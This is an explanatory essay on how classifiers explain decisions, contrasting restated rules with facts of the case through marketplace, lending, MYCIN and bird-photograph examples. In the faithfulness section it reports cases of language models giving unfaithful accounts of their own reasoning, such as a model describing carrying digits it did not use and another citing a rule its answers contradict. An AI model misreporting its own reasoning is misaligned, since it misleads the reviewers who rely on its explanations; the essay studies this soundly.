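# Explaining a classifier's decision: the facts of the case versus a restatement of the rule

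## Rules, cases and the explanations a classifier can give

A classifier assigns an item one label from a fixed set. Marketplaces use classifiers to find listings that break policy, banks use them on loan applications, and biologists use them to identify species in photographs. The item being classified is called the instance. A rule is a general statement of what qualifies an item for a label, such as a clause of a content policy or the definition of a class. Some classifiers return a short explanation with the label, often a sentence or two of ordinary prose. Where the decision matters, the explanation may be read by a reviewer, a person who checks the classifier's decision and can confirm or reverse it.

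A classifier's explanation can restate the rule, or it can name the facts of the case that met it. Both may be true, and they can look much the same. But a reader who has only the rule still has to work out how it applies to the case, and the classifier may have made its mistake at that step.

### Two listings and four explanations

Suppose a marketplace has the rule "Listings may not offer prescription medicines for sale." One seller posts Listing 1, "Amoxicillin 500 mg, 20 capsules, unopened, £10". Another posts Listing 2, "Empty amoxicillin tin, 1970s, for display, £10". The classifier can flag or allow each listing, and it flags both.

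The first flag is right. Amoxicillin is a penicillin antibiotic, and the NHS's *About amoxicillin*, a guide for patients from the UK's health service, lists it as available only on prescription. The second flag is wrong, because an empty tin is not a medicine. Here are four explanations that the classifier might attach to the first flag:

- (A) "It breaks our rules."
- (B) "Listings may not offer prescription medicines for sale."
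- (C) "It is an unopened item at £10."
- (D) "It offers 20 capsules of amoxicillin, a prescription-only medicine, for £10."

Explanation A is a label restatement, which only repeats the decision in other words. B is a rule restatement, which quotes or paraphrases the rule and contains nothing about the instance. The seller still learns from B that the objection concerns medicines and not, say, counterfeit goods. C gives true facts about the listing, but the rule does not mention packaging or price, and C would fit an unopened box of tea at £10 equally well.

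D is an instance-specific explanation because it connects facts of this instance to the conditions of the rule: the capsules are the medicine, and the £10 price makes the listing an offer for sale. Its claim that amoxicillin is prescription-only comes from outside the listing, but a reviewer who doubts it can look it up.

B reads as well under Listing 2 as it did under Listing 1. The reviewer sees the word "amoxicillin" and a rule about prescription medicines, and finds nothing false in the explanation. A also fits, in that nothing in its wording reveals the mistake.

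Writing D for Listing 2 is harder because the writer has to complete the sentence "It offers". The accurate completion is "an empty tin that once held amoxicillin", and the writer cannot then add "a prescription-only medicine", because the tin isn't one. A less careful writer, or a language model, might still produce "It offers amoxicillin, a prescription-only medicine, for £10", which the first word of the listing shows to be false. A hurried reviewer could miss the error, but D gives them a specific claim to check, which B does not, since a rule alone cannot settle which instances fall under it.

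People have been dissatisfied with explanations like B for decades. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes early expert systems, programs that reasoned with rules from human specialists. Many of them explained their decisions simply by putting these rules into words. This proved inadequate, and researchers began to develop arguments for why a system made a particular decision. The early systems did at least show rules that they used, whereas a classifier trained on thousands of labelled listings may show a policy clause that played no part in its decision.

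### What an explanation explains

The reviewer of Listing 1 wants a local explanation, which is an account of why the classifier flagged that listing. A manager deciding whether to install the classifier wants a global explanation, which is an account of how it treats listings in general. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) illustrates the difference with a small decision tree, a model that works through a branching series of questions. The whole tree is a global explanation, and the path that one instance took through it is a local one. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender's model that starts from a base score of 0.4. One applicant's low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, so the score is 0.8 and the lender refuses the loan.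 Across many applicants, the average size of each contribution is 0.55 for defaults, 0.35 for income and 0.22 for the job. Those averages show which features matter most to the model, but not why the lender refused this applicant. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that explaining one applicant's result does not give an understanding of the whole system either. B is general, but it is not a global explanation of the classifier, because it describes the marketplace's policy and the classifier also flags empty tins. A true global explanation might be "it flags nearly every listing that names a prescription drug", which would have given warning of Listing 2.

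A justification explains why a label is right for an instance, whether or not it describes how the classifier reached that label. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives a similar definition. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the distinction with a photograph of a water bird. "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes" justifies the label with evidence that anyone can see. "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" describes the mechanism, the computation inside the network, and would mean little to a birdwatcher. A justification can differ from the mechanism even when the answer is right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using parallel computations, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit.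 When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. That method justifies the answer, but it differs from the computation the researchers traced. (Anthropic cautions that its tracing captures only a fraction of what the model computes.) Similarly, D justifies the flag on Listing 1 whatever happened inside the classifier. The flag on Listing 2 has no justification, because the label is wrong, but it does have a mechanism, perhaps just a reaction to the word "amoxicillin".

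The literature uses "justification" in more than one sense. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reserves the word for the use of a model as a whole, over everyone it might assess. For Tajouri and colleagues, justifications are reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable to the person who receives it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) distinguishes the internal process that produces a result from the external reasons for it, and argues that legal justification is the proper standard for protecting the rights of people whom a credit model scores. It also accepts that a language model could write "seemingly convincing" reasons of this kind.

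An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it names what actually produced the classifier's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give an example from lending, in which an explanation cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it. Readers could not detect this from the explanation alone, however carefully they read it, because the problem is that it doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness, because people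 who rate an explanation are rating its plausibility.

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, conclude that explanations by language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help predict a model's behaviour. They had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what each would answer on a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the accuracy of predictions made without them and perfect accuracy. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

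In one of those failures, GPT-5.2 received a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a rule of "not taking active measures". When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. The rule cannot explain both answers, but anyone who saw only the first would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's explanation of itself can reveal. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, hold that a language model has no access to the process behind its own answers, so genuine introspection is unlikely. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. They infer that models have some self-knowledge. Their result is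 an average over thousands of cases, so it gives little assurance about the one sentence under Listing 1. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), measuring faithfulness is an open problem because every test relies on a proxy, and different proxies can give conflicting results.

### Who reads the explanation

Liao and Varshney list five groups of people who want explanations, among them business owners and regulators. Of the five, the reviewer, the person affected and the developer matter most for a single flagged listing or refused loan. The same person may need different explanations at different times. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when learning to use it, and its reasoning about a particular patient when treating that patient.

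The reviewer must decide whether the label is right for this listing. A justification that the reviewer can check against the listing on the screen helps, and D supplies one. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown found that justifications significantly helped people without machine-learning expertise judge whether predictions were accurate. Separate experiments are needed to show whether content moderators benefit too.

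An explanation can help a reviewer even if it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because the sensible-looking highlights would mark the correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how it decides. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore recommend treating a language model's explanation as an argument for a human to weigh. They also maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with that advice. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the reviewer checks each claim in D and then acts on the listing itself.

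The seller or loan applicant must decide whether to accept the decision, change something or contest it. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people whom algorithmic decisions could affect, connects explanations with these actions. The seller of the tin who receives B can protest that the listing offers no medicine, but has to guess what the classifier identified as medicine. If the explanation is "It offers amoxicillin", the seller can reply that the tin is empty. The seller of the capsules may not have known that amoxicillin needs a prescription, and D provides that information. A refused borrower may want advice instead. Tajouri and colleagues regard "you should increase your monthly income by 100 euros" as more useful to an applicant than being told that their income is below a threshold.

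A justification is not enough for the developer, who must decide whether the classifier is working as intended and, if not, what to repair. Suppose the classifier reacts to the word "amoxicillin" regardless of the surrounding text. D is still a true and convincing explanation of the first flag, and a reviewer who relies on it will reach the right decision. But a developer who takes D as a description of how the classifier works will conclude that it can tell capsules from packaging, and will not fix the fault that makes it flag the empty tin.

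## The parts of a reason: a rule, a fact and the step between them

Two philosophical schemes name the parts of a reason, one from the study of science and the other from the study of argument. They show what explanation B leaves out by stating only the rule, and what explanation D adds.

### General laws and particular conditions

When someone puts a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. Hempel and Oppenheim, two philosophers of science, used this example in 1948 to show what an explanation contains. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves the mercury more room, so its level falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass, and the level climbs. Some of the statements in this account describe the particular case: the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and it is in hot water. The others are general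 laws, among them the laws of how mercury and glass expand with heat. Together they entail a description of the event:

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (conditions of the case)
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
therefore E (description of the event)

The laws alone would not explain the drop, because they also hold for a thermometer in a drawer. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, calls this form of explanation the "covering-law model". He also allows an inductive mode, in which the laws and conditions make the event probable but not certain.

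An explanation sometimes needs only general statements. Salmon's history of the subject, *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, gives the example of astronomers who derive the behaviour of double stars from celestial mechanics. They need no particular conditions because they are explaining a regularity. Similarly, if a new employee asks why the marketplace never allows amoxicillin, two general statements are a complete answer: the site bars prescription medicines, and amoxicillin is one. But the seller of Listing 1 is asking about one flag, so the answer has to include a fact about that listing.

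Unlike a law of nature, a policy clause can be broken. If we substitute the clause for L and the facts of Listing 1 for C, we can conclude that the listing breaks the policy. This justifies the flag, but explaining how the classifier produced it would require a law about the classifier in place of the clause.

### Data, warrant and backing

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin began from an argument between two people. In his example, retold in *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002), someone claims that Harry is a British subject, and a challenger asks for grounds. The claimant offers the fact, or data, that Harry was born in Bermuda. When the challenger asks how this fact supports the claim, the claimant replies that "a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject". This is a warrant, a general statement that permits the move from the fact to the claim. If the challenger doubts the warrant too, the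 claimant gives its backing, here the British Nationality Acts. The word "generally" leaves room for a rebuttal, such as that neither of Harry's parents was British.

For a flagged listing, the data are facts of the listing, the warrant is the clause, and the backing is whatever gives the clause its authority. ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)* shows why the data need a warrant. Harry's birth in Bermuda could also support the claim that he knows how to behave in a humid climate, because Bermuda is humid for much of the year. Explanation C lacks a warrant, so "It is an unopened item at £10" could equally support a claim about postage or gift wrapping.

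| Explanation | Rule (law or warrant) | Facts of the listing (conditions or data) | Application step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "It breaks our rules" | None | None | None |
| B, the quoted clause | Stated in full | None | None |
| C, "an unopened item at £10" | None | Packaging and price | None |
| D, "20 capsules of amoxicillin, a prescription-only medicine, for £10" | Implied | The capsules and the price | The capsules count as a prescription medicine |

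D's wording suggests the rule but does not state it, so readers who don't already know the policy may also need B.

### The application step

Harry's case is easy because the fact and the warrant both contain the words "born in Bermuda". Listing 1 does not contain the words "prescription medicine". Let P(x) mean "x offers a prescription medicine for sale" and V(x) mean "x breaks the policy". The rule is then:

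for every x, if P(x) then V(x)

To conclude V(Listing 1), someone has to establish P(Listing 1), but the listing contains only "Amoxicillin 500 mg, 20 capsules, unopened, £10". The application step is the claim that a fact of the instance counts as what the rule describes, in this case that these capsules at this price count as a prescription medicine for sale. This claim can have its own data, warrant and backing. For Listing 1, the data are the capsules, the warrant is that amoxicillin is available only on prescription, and the backing is the NHS's guide.

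*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law*, explains why this step causes trouble. Facts do not come labelled as instances of a rule, so somebody has to recognise them as such. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A motor car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car are. Schauer (2008), a legal theorist, describes this as a distinction between the core of a rule and the hard cases at its edge, which Hart called the penumbra.

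Hart also uses the term "open texture" for the uncertainty at the edge of a general word. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* quotes the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who illustrates the idea with gold. People define gold well enough to distinguish it from other metals, but they could always imagine a substance that their definition had not provided for. More definitions reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it because, as Hart points out, definitions also contain general words that need interpreting. In a borderline case, the decider has to ask whether the new thing resembles the plain cases closely enough and in the respects that matter. Hart regards the answer as a choice, but one the decider can defend with reasons.

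Suppose a seller posts Listing 3, "Amoxicillin 500 mg for aquarium fish, 20 capsules, £10". The seller and the marketplace can agree on the wording of the clause and the contents of the packet, and still disagree about whether capsules for fish are prescription medicines under the clause. Quoting the clause or saying "It offers amoxicillin" does not help them. A useful explanation would give a reason the seller can dispute, such as "The capsules contain the same drug at the same dose as those for people, so we treat them as a prescription medicine".

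Lawyers sometimes omit this step too. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* describes a hypothetical judge who writes only that the plaintiff wins because *Marbury v. Madison*, a famous American precedent, "so dictates". Informed readers might doubt that the precedent is relevant to the case, and the judge has given them no reasoning to assess.

A seller may dispute a fact or the rule itself rather than the application step. Hart also warns legal theorists against exaggerating the uncertainty of rules, since plain cases recur constantly and people agree about them. Most flags on a marketplace may well be plain cases. But both sides can usually read the rule and the listing, so when they disagree, a likely reason is that they apply the rule to the listing differently.

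### The argument against a rule alone

The case against explanation B has three premises:

1. An explanation should let the reader judge whether the label fits this instance.
2. A rule is the same for every instance it covers.
3. What is the same for all of them cannot show that this one belongs.

A rule alone therefore does not do what an explanation should do. There is a serious objection to each premise, and the second and third need some revision.

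An explanation should let the reader judge this instance. Schauer's article *Giving Reasons* suggests a different purpose. Schauer argues that a reason is by nature more general than the decision it supports, and that giving one commits a person, at least on the face of it, to treating like cases alike. A marketplace that quotes the medicines clause to one seller makes it harder for itself to overlook another seller's penicillin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes a related difference. Institutions often argue that it would be inconsistent to depart from an earlier decision, while individuals often just try to get the present question right.

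The objection does not refute the premise, because an explanation can serve both purposes, and it does not favour B over D. The facts in D could recur in other listings, so a marketplace that gives D commits itself to flagging other sales of amoxicillin capsules. That is easier to hold it to than the commitment in B, which is only to flag whatever it later decides to call a prescription medicine. The objection does show that "instance-specific" cannot mean "unique to the instance", since the listing's serial number is unique but would not explain the decision.

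**A rule is the same for every instance it covers.** However, the classifier can choose different clauses for different listings. If a policy has 20 clauses and each is equally likely to apply, learning which one the classifier chose provides log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The figure is smaller if some clauses come up more often than others. It is about 3.1 bits if one clause accounts for half of all flags and the other 19 share the rest equally. Learning the clause provides no information if the label is already "prohibited: prescription medicine", because that label names the clause.

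This information tells the reader what kind of violation the classifier reported. It does not help the reader judge whether the listing really is a violation of that kind, because Listings 1 and 2 receive the same clause. So the premise should be that a rule is the same for every instance *flagged under it*, and the argument then applies within each clause. The argument is also stronger against a broad clause than against a narrow one. If the policy had a separate clause that barred "capsules of amoxicillin", quoting it under Listing 2 would nearly expose the mistake, because the reader would look for capsules and find a tin.

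**Text that is the same for every flagged listing cannot show that a particular one breaks the rule.** A membership card seems to be a counterexample. Every card has the same design, yet it shows that its holder is a member, because the club gives cards only to members. A quoted clause could work the same way if the classifier attached it only to listings that broke the rule. Suppose that 95 of every 100 listings flagged under the medicines clause do break it. A reader who knows that figure and sees "flagged under the medicines clause" already knows that the listing has a 95% chance of breaking the rule, and the text of the clause adds no further evidence. The reader would also be relying on the classifier's record, but a reviewer's task is to find the five listings it flagged by mistake.

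Another reply is that the reader has the listing on the screen and can apply the rule herself. Hart describes a father who tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. The boy can then recognise for himself when to do so. In the same way, a reviewer who reads B and looks at Listing 2 may notice that a tin is not a medicine. The rule and the listing together can be enough for a correct judgement, so the premise should claim only that the rule alone cannot show which judgement is correct.

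In that case the reviewer has applied the rule herself, in effect classifying the listing again. She still does not know what the classifier treated as a medicine, so she cannot tell whether it misinterpreted the listing or detected something she missed. The extra work is small for a one-line listing and much greater for a two-hour video. It is also hardest in borderline cases, where she would most want to see how someone else had applied the rule.

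### What the expert systems left out

The designers of early expert systems worked on a related problem. MYCIN, a 1970s program, advised doctors on infections by applying several hundred rules. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how a doctor could type WHY whenever the program asked a question. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply and the conditions it had already established for this patient's organism, including its rod shape and its reaction to a standard stain. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, these facts would give "strongly suggestive evidence" for a family of gut bacteria.

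MYCIN's explanations therefore restated its rules, but they gave more than explanation B does because they matched the rule's conditions to facts about the patient. A doctor could then type HOW to find the origin of any of those facts. For the stain, the program replied "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor had answered. This also shows that the doctor had made the application step by looking at the evidence and entering it in the vocabulary of the rules, so the program only had to match terms.

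When William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he found that the program didn't contain the reasons for the rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. His paper *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, explains that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, and that doctors should avoid it because this change is undesirable. MYCIN could apply the rule to a six-year-old and report that it had done so, but it had no representation of the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

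Clancey wants this support for a practical reason, which is that somebody who knows the basis of a rule also knows when to break it. If an infection may kill a child and only tetracycline will treat it, a doctor should accept the stained teeth. Support has no natural stopping point, since an account of the tetracycline rule could continue down to the chemistry of the bond. Clancey answers that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already understand, and few of them ask why stained teeth are undesirable. He later made more modest claims for such accounts. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he calls them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people to interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

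Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, identified the same gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of a heart drug. He compared such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. In informal trials, medical students and fellows asked questions aloud while using the advisor. One asked why it had recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout answered that the patient was about to have surgery, and that surgery can increase sensitivity to the drug. The first half is a fact of the case, and the second half supports the rule.

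To fix this, Swartout had another program write the advisor. That program combined medical facts with general methods of treatment and recorded each step, and XPLAIN used the record to justify the finished advisor's behaviour. He reported that these explanations were better than those of the old advisor, which could only translate its own code into English.

Clancey and Swartout wanted deeper support for the rule, which Toulmin calls backing. Explanation B has a different fault: it lacks data. A marketplace could add backing to B: "Listings may not offer prescription medicines for sale, because these can harm people who take them without a doctor's advice." This explains the clause better, but it is just as wrong for the empty tin. Backing is more useful for Listing 3. If the clause is meant to stop people from treating themselves, the marketplace can ask whether buyers are likely to swallow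 capsules sold for fish.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt repayments are more than 40% of their income. "Your repayments are 46% of your income, and our limit is 40%" is a complete reason. It contains the rule and the fact, and the application step is comparing 46 with 40. That step leaves no room for dispute because "more than 40" is a mathematical concept. Zeifert notes that Waismann contrasted the closed texture of such concepts with the open texture of ordinary ones.

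MYCIN had a rule of this kind, which treated a white blood count below 2.5 units as evidence for three species of bacteria. A patient's count of 1.9 meets the condition, so a doctor needs no further explanation of why the rule applies, but might still ask why a low count suggests those bacteria. Clancey explains that a shortage of white cells weakens the immune system, so organisms that normally live in the body can cause an infection. This explanation supports the rule but adds no evidence that the patient met its condition.

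Applying a threshold still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide whether overtime counts as income and whether a loan from a parent counts as debt. A refused applicant may want to contest those choices. Hart warns that fixing a rule's terms in advance settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what they will be like. For example, a 40% limit excludes an applicant who is over it today, even if their salary will double next month.

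A single fact can show that a listing violates a policy, but it can't show that the listing complies. A listing violates a 20-clause policy if it meets all the conditions of any one clause, so showing that there is no violation means finding an unmet condition in every clause. A list of 20 unmet conditions would be tedious to read, while "We found no violation" only restates the label.

In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the doctor asked MYCIN why it had ruled out streptococcus. Only one of MYCIN's rules could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that rule required a round organism. This organism was a rod. MYCIN could give a short answer because the doctor had asked about a single conclusion, and one failed condition fully explained why the program had not reached it.

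The same approach works for Listing 2. If a reviewer asks why the marketplace should allow it, the answer is "The tin is empty, so the listing offers no medicine". This names a fact about the listing and the condition that the listing fails to meet. It does not show that the listing complies with the other 19 clauses, and anyone who wants to be sure of that has to check them or trust that somebody else did. A listing for a wooden chess set is harder to explain because it does not resemble anything the clauses cover. The best explanation may be a plain description of the item, followed by the claim that no clause covers such things.

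**Many weak signs.** Suppose the marketplace also prohibits fraudulent listings, and 1% of its listings are fraudulent. A listing for a camera has four suspicious features: the account is two days old, the price is very low, the photograph also appears on another site, and the seller wants payment by bank transfer. Each feature is five times as common among fraudulent listings as among honest ones. If the features are independent within each group, each one multiplies the odds of fraud by five. The odds start at 1 to 99, and the probability rises as follows:

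| Signs counted | Odds of fraud | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 56% |
| 4 | 625 to 99 | 86% |

"The account is two days old" is true of this case and relevant to the rule, but it is misleading as an explanation of the flag, because that fact alone would leave a 95% chance that the seller was honest. The application step is the claim that the four facts together count as evidence of fraud, so the explanation has to name all four and make clear that it depends on their combination. This is Hempel's inductive mode, in which the facts make the conclusion probable. Medical experts often reason in a similar way. Clancey found that in diagnosing meningitis they relied on weak associations between observations and conclusions, without working through the causes in between.

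When a doctor asked MYCIN how it had identified an organism as *E. coli*, the program listed three rules and a running total of certainty, which rose from 0.47 to 0.55 and then to 0.74. It also listed the doctor's own earlier suggestion that the organism was *E. coli*. The answer showed that the conclusion depended on more than one rule, but it omitted a close alternative. MYCIN had also assigned a certainty of 0.70 to a different organism, bacteroides, and the doctor had to ask another question to find that out.

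Adding up signs also requires care, because some overlap or cancel each other. In Clancey's example, a patient's head injury makes infection by skin organisms so likely that the patient's age, normally a weak clue, becomes irrelevant. On the marketplace, a two-day-old account will almost always have no reviews, so listing both facts in an explanation counts much the same evidence twice.

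## Two conditions on an explanation, from image classification

In machine learning, the difference between rules and cases appears in work by Hendricks and colleagues, who in 2016 built a system that named the species of bird in a photograph and added a sentence to justify the name. The sentence had to meet two conditions: image relevance, which means that it describes what is in that particular photograph, and class relevance, which means that it mentions features that distinguish the species from others.

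Their example is a photograph of a western grebe. "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" is true of it, but would also fit a Laysan albatross. Such a sentence is a description, which has image relevance but may lack class relevance. A definition lists the features of the species, so it has class relevance, but the bird in the photograph may not show all of them. An explanation should meet both conditions. For the grebe, it might mention the long white neck, the pointed yellow beak and the red eye, which rules out the albatross.

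The marketplace explanations follow the same pattern. C ("an unopened item at £10") is a description, B (the quoted clause) is a definition, and D meets both conditions.

Class relevance depends on the alternative classes and on the sentence as a whole. A red eye separates the western grebe from the albatross but not from the eared grebe, which also has red eyes. According to Hendricks and colleagues, an all-black bird with a bright red eye is a bronzed cowbird, although neither "black" nor "red eye" alone would identify the species. The four signs of fraud in the camera listing worked together in the same way.

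### How the system learned to write explanations

The researchers used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, with five written sentences for each photograph. An image classifier with 84% accuracy converted each photograph into a list of numbers and predicted the species. A sentence generator, a neural network that produces one word at a time, received both the numbers and the predicted species. At each step, it uses these inputs and the words so far to assign a probability to every possible next word, and the system draws a word from those probabilities.

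Two quantities guided the training. The relevance loss measures how poorly the generator predicts the sentences that people wrote:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(next word | earlier words, image, class)

The sum covers every word of the N sentences in a training batch. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but the loss needs one because it is minimised.) A low loss means the generator gives high probability to the words people chose. But people often wrote sentences that fit several species, such as "This is a white bird with grey wings", so a generator that only imitates them can produce vague sentences.

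The researchers therefore added a reward for class relevance. A separate network, the sentence classifier, estimates the species from the sentence alone, without the photograph. The reward for a sentence s is the probability that it gives to the correct class C:

R(s) = p(C | s)

The sentence classifier named the correct species for 22% of the human-written sentences that were not in its training data, compared with about 0.5% for guessing among 200 species. Information measures for text build on the same idea of scoring a sentence by what it reveals about the label.

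Training on this reward is difficult because the sentence is drawn at random. A neural network learns by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the objective. The average reward over all possible sentences changes smoothly with the weights, but there are far too many sentences to compute it. Drawing one sentence avoids that computation, but then a tiny change in the weights either leaves the words unchanged or abruptly switches one of them, so there is no gradient to follow.

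A technique called REINFORCE solves this by rewriting the gradient of the average reward:

∇ Σ p(s) R(s) = Σ R(s) ∇p(s) = Σ p(s) R(s) ∇log p(s)

The last step uses the identity ∇p(s) = p(s) ∇log p(s). The result is an average over sentences from the generator, so it can be estimated from a sample, and only log p(s), which is smooth, has to be differentiated. In practice, the system draws a sentence and raises its probability in proportion to its reward. If "a black bird" had a reward of 0.02 and "an all-black bird with a red eye" had a reward of 0.4, the update towards the longer sentence would be 20 times as strong.

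The complete objective, which training minimises, is:

L − λ × (average of R(s))

The number λ sets the weight of class relevance relative to imitation of the human sentences. Only the relevance loss ties the words to the photograph. The reward does not depend on the photograph, so a sentence that lists the usual features of a western grebe earns the same reward whether or not the grebe in the photograph shows them.

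### A rule restatement built as a model

For comparison, the researchers trained a description model, which received only the photograph, and a definition model, which received only the species. The definition model therefore produced the same sentence for every photograph of a species, so it could only do the equivalent of restating the rule in the marketplace example.

For photographs of two downy woodpeckers, the definition model generated descriptions that gave both birds a white breast, black wings and "a red spot on its head". Many downy woodpeckers have this spot, but only the first of these two does. The full explanation model generated a description with a red spot for the first bird and one with a black and white striped head for the second. The second description is accurate, but it replaces a feature that helps identify the species with one that other black and white birds may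 share.

The woodpecker definition is worse than explanation B in one respect, because it is worded as an observation ("this bird has") even though the model had no access to the bird. B is plainly a general statement, so a reader knows that it doesn't describe the particular listing.

The researchers also trained two partial versions of their system, one without the reward and one without the species label. They scored all five models as follows:

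| Model | Input | Reward for class relevance | CIDEr (higher is better) | Class rank, 1 to 200 (lower is better) | Expert rank, 1 to 5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Image | No | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Definition | Label | No | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Partial version | Image and label | No | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Partial version | Image | Yes | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
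| Explanation | Image and label | Yes | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

CIDEr measures how many short runs of words a sentence shares with the human sentences for the same photograph, with more credit for unusual runs. For the class rank, the researchers compared each generated sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species, ordered the species by similarity, and recorded the position of the correct one. For the expert rank, two experienced bird watchers ordered the five models' sentences by how well they explained the classification, and each model's positions were averaged.

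The explanation model came first on every measure, but the scores are weaker evidence than they look. Definitions beat descriptions on CIDEr, the measure of image relevance, although the definition model never received an image. This is probably because birds of one species look alike, so a list of typical features usually matches what people wrote about the photograph. A high CIDEr score therefore doesn't show that a model used the photograph. People also wrote their sentences to describe the birds, not to explain a classification, and neither automatic measure compares the words with the photograph.

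The bird watchers did judge explanations, but there were only two of them and they ranked sentences for 91 photographs. If they had ordered the sentences at random, differences of 0.15 to 0.2 between two models' average ranks would have been common. The gap between explanations and definitions is 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap between explanations and descriptions, 0.33, is somewhat better evidence of a real difference. The paper's text puts descriptions second in the experts' ranking, but its numbers put definitions second. The partial version without the label had the second-best CIDEr score and the worst expert rank, which is another reason not to rely on the automatic scores alone.

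The experiment therefore does not establish that bird watchers prefer explanations to definitions. It is also a lenient test of definitions, because most photographs in a random sample show a typical bird and the classifier is usually right about the species. A definition goes wrong when the bird is unusual or the label is mistaken. A reviewer is there to catch those cases, and an average over 91 photographs provides little information about them.

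### Typical features that the bird does not have

The explanation model could still invent evidence. Hendricks and colleagues tested this by deliberately giving it the wrong species. When they gave it a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", the name of a brightly coloured bird, the model described colours the swallow does not have, including a red belly. For a Baltimore oriole with the same false label, the colours it described were closer to the bird's own yellow-orange, so the photograph had some influence.

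This fault is serious for a reviewer because the false label is used to support itself. The false claim that the empty tin "offers amoxicillin" has the same fault, because it reads like an explanation of the specific case but takes its content from the label.

An explanation can cite a feature that is not in the photograph even when the label is correct. In *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017) show a pigeon guillemot, a seabird, whose black beak the 2016 model had described as orange. They explain that when a feature is common in a class, a model may learn to cite it even if the photograph does not show it.

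The full paper describes a repair. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, kept the 2016 generator and added a check on its output:

1. The generator produces 100 candidate sentences for the photograph.
2. A program splits each sentence into phrases, such as "red beak" and "black face".
3. A grounding model, which matches phrases to parts of an image, finds the region that fits each phrase best and scores the match.
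4. A network called the phrase-critic combines the phrases, regions and scores into one score for the sentence.
5. The system discards awkwardly worded sentences and outputs the one with the highest score.

The phrase-critic is needed because the raw matching scores are not comparable across phrases. A correct match for "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct match for "yellow eye", since a belly has a less definite outline.

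To train the phrase-critic, the researchers made ten false sentences for each photograph by changing details in true ones, for example from "red head" to "black head". A false sentence still mentioned some features that the bird had, so the network had to notice which details were wrong. The training loss for a pair of sentences was:

max(0, score of false sentence − score of true sentence + 1)

The loss is zero only if the true sentence scores at least one point higher than the other. If the true sentence scored 1.4 and the other 0.9, for example, the loss would be 0.5, and training would push the scores further apart.

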